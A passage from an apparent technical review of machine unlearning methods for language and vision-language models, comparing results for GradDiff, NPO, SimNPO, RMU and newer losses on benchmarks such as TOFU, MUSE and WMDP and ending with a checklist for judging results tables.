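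| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 61 | 54 |
| SCRUB | 31 | 59 |
| IdkNLL | 34 | 31 |
| RMU | 18 | 31 |
| MANU | 4 | 22 |
| NPO | 0 | −1 |

SCRUB, from 2023, trains a model to match its original outputs on retain data and depart from them on forget data. MANU, a 2025 method for image models, prunes neurons linked to the target. GradDiff scored high, but it reduced accuracy on one kind of retain question, classification from an image, from 72% to 48% on LLaVA and from 87% to 57% on Qwen.

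NPO lowered the retain and forget scores equally, as plain gradient ascent did. It ranked last, but the comparison may have left out the retain loss that most people use with NPO. If so, the ranking is weak evidence of how NPO usually performs.

On Zephyr-7B, GradDiff scored 51% on MMLU and 28.5% on the hazardous questions in the *RA$^2$* run. RMU did better on both, with 56% and 27%. In Ataee and Triantafillou's run on the same model, GradDiff lowered MMLU to 26%, so it can look like a respectable baseline or a useless one depending on which paper runs it.

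### Weighted ascent, early stopping and refusals

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), the GradDiff variant that pushes less on tokens the model already finds unlikely, has this forget loss:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,\log p_k\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability of the $k$-th token, and training treats $p_k^\alpha$ as a fixed weight. At $\alpha=1$, a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight that a certain token gets.

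In Yüce and colleagues' TOFU tests, where every method was tuned with the same kind of search, this small change put WGA well ahead of GradDiff at both model sizes and almost level with SimNPO at 8B, though still behind the newer ATWU and JensUn.

Stopping earlier may also make a simple method usable, since the best gradient ascent run in Shkabrii and colleagues' search on MUSE News kept most of the model's utility. Knowing when to stop is hard, because a single extra pass determined the privacy score of the winning GradDiff system at SemEval. In the *CALIBURN* runs, NPO's score on the hazardous questions changed by only three points between one epoch and three, so stopping at the wrong time would have mattered much less.

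Refusal training with a preference loss matches newer methods on retained ability but may not remove the old answers from the model. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, tested one such method, IdkDPO, on Llama 2 7B with TOFU's 10-author set. IdkDPO's Model Utility was 0.57, about the same as NPO's and SimNPO's. The model's replies shared almost no wording with the old answers, yet it still gave those answers an average probability of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model and 0.06 for NPO.

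IdkNLL, which uses ordinary training, had a similar weakness on Qwen3-VL. It trained the model not to write the answers, but the model could still identify them. The score for written answers to text questions about the target fell from 59 to 14, while classification accuracy on text questions stayed at 86%.

Simple methods may compare even better with newer ones on harder tests. Hu and colleagues report that simple methods such as gradient ascent did better on average than more recent ones on BLUR, a benchmark that mixes forget and retain content and includes relearning.

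### Which leads survive

SimNPO has had the most outside testing. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced it, reports a better trade-off than NPO's. Three of NPO's four inventors co-wrote that paper, so they are unlikely to have run NPO carelessly. In tests by other teams, SimNPO beat NPO in seven of nine comparisons. It won four of Tang and Khanna's five tests. Three other teams gave both methods an overall score on TOFU's largest forget set, and SimNPO won in Dorna and colleagues' ranking, Yang and colleagues' tuned runs and Yüce and colleagues' 8B test, but lost in Yüce and colleagues' 1B test. Some of the wins are narrow, and all depend on how each study combines forgetting with retained ability.

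Outside teams have re-run at least five other methods that came after GradDiff:

| Method | Result when others ran it |
|---|---|
| RMU | First in the twelve-method WMDP study; first among existing methods in Tang and Khanna's cybersecurity table, using published figures |
| JensUn | First on TOFU at 1B; MMLU of 23% after WMDP in *RA$^2$* |
| PDU | Between third and fifth of six in five tests |
| KUDA | Behind RMU on both hazardous questions and MMLU in *RA$^2$* |
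| MANU | Fifth and sixth of nine in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* |

Counting SimNPO, three of the six methods ranked first at least once when other teams tested them, and only SimNPO and RMU did so more than once. The sample is small and uneven, several of the re-runs come from teams promoting a rival method, and outsiders can tune a method badly. JensUn's 23% on MMLU is no better than guessing, so those settings had broken the model, and a better search for settings might have avoided that.

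The comparisons covered so far include only the inventors' own results for other recent methods, including ATWU, PINT, CLReg and EvoMU. EvoMU shows how a long search can produce a lead. A small language model writes candidate loss functions, the system trains a model with each one, and the language model then modifies the best. The search scores candidates partly on word overlap and answer probability, and the final results, in which EvoMU ranks first, also include these measures.

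Batorski and Swoboda also report that some randomly sampled losses were competitive with NPO before any refinement. Beating NPO on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that the idea behind a new loss is right.

### The case for a lower peak

A developer with a large model may be able to afford only a few runs. If a share $q$ of the settings in a reasonable range gives an acceptable model, the chance that at least one of $n$ random tries succeeds is

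$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A method that works at half of its settings has an 88% chance of succeeding within three tries, compared with 27% for one that works at a tenth of them. The first method is the better choice even if the second has a slightly higher best score.

The strongest argument for many newer methods is that they work across a wider range of settings, but their inventors have to show that this is true. NPO's bounded loss should make it steadier than gradient ascent, yet in the *CALIBURN* runs on the Harry Potter novels, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the score on forget questions from 15 to 41. At $\beta=0.1$, doubling the epochs from five to ten raised the score to 39, although more training should have meant more forgetting.

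The evidence for CLReg is better, because adding it to SimNPO on TOFU raised the overall score from 0.69 to between 0.77 and 0.79 at any weight from 0.3 to 2. The weight did affect the replies to forget questions, which were about as coherent as plain SimNPO's at 0.3 but much more garbled and repetitive at the default of 1.

The best single score can also mislead when deletion requests are repeated. Over four requests on MUSE News, plain SimNPO lost 37% of its retain score between the first and the last, while the version with CLReg lost 3%. But the CLReg version also forgot less with each request, so the two ended with similar overall scores. Setting CLReg's weight to 0.3 gave the most coherent replies on TOFU, but here the retain score collapsed by the third request at that weight.

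### Reading a results table

These checks catch most misleading leads:

1. Find out who produced each row. The researchers may have trained the model, downloaded it or copied the score from another paper.
2. Check that every method started from the same model and had to forget the same material. A model that has unlearned two subjects will look inefficient in a table about one.
3. Look up the older methods' learning rates, batch sizes and retain losses. If only the new method got a search, discount its lead.
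4. Look for GradDiff with a tuned retain weight. If it is missing or has destroyed the model, the table can't show that the new method was needed.
5. Compare the older methods' scores with those that other papers report on the same model. A new method that beats an unusually weak NPO run may not beat a good one.
6. For data deletion, find the retrained model's row. A method that scores "better" than that model on forgetting has gone too far.
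7. Compare the lead with the spread between repeated runs. If the paper gives no spread, treat a lead of a few points as a tie.
8. Read some replies, both to forget questions and to ordinary requests. A high score can come from a model that only repeats one word.
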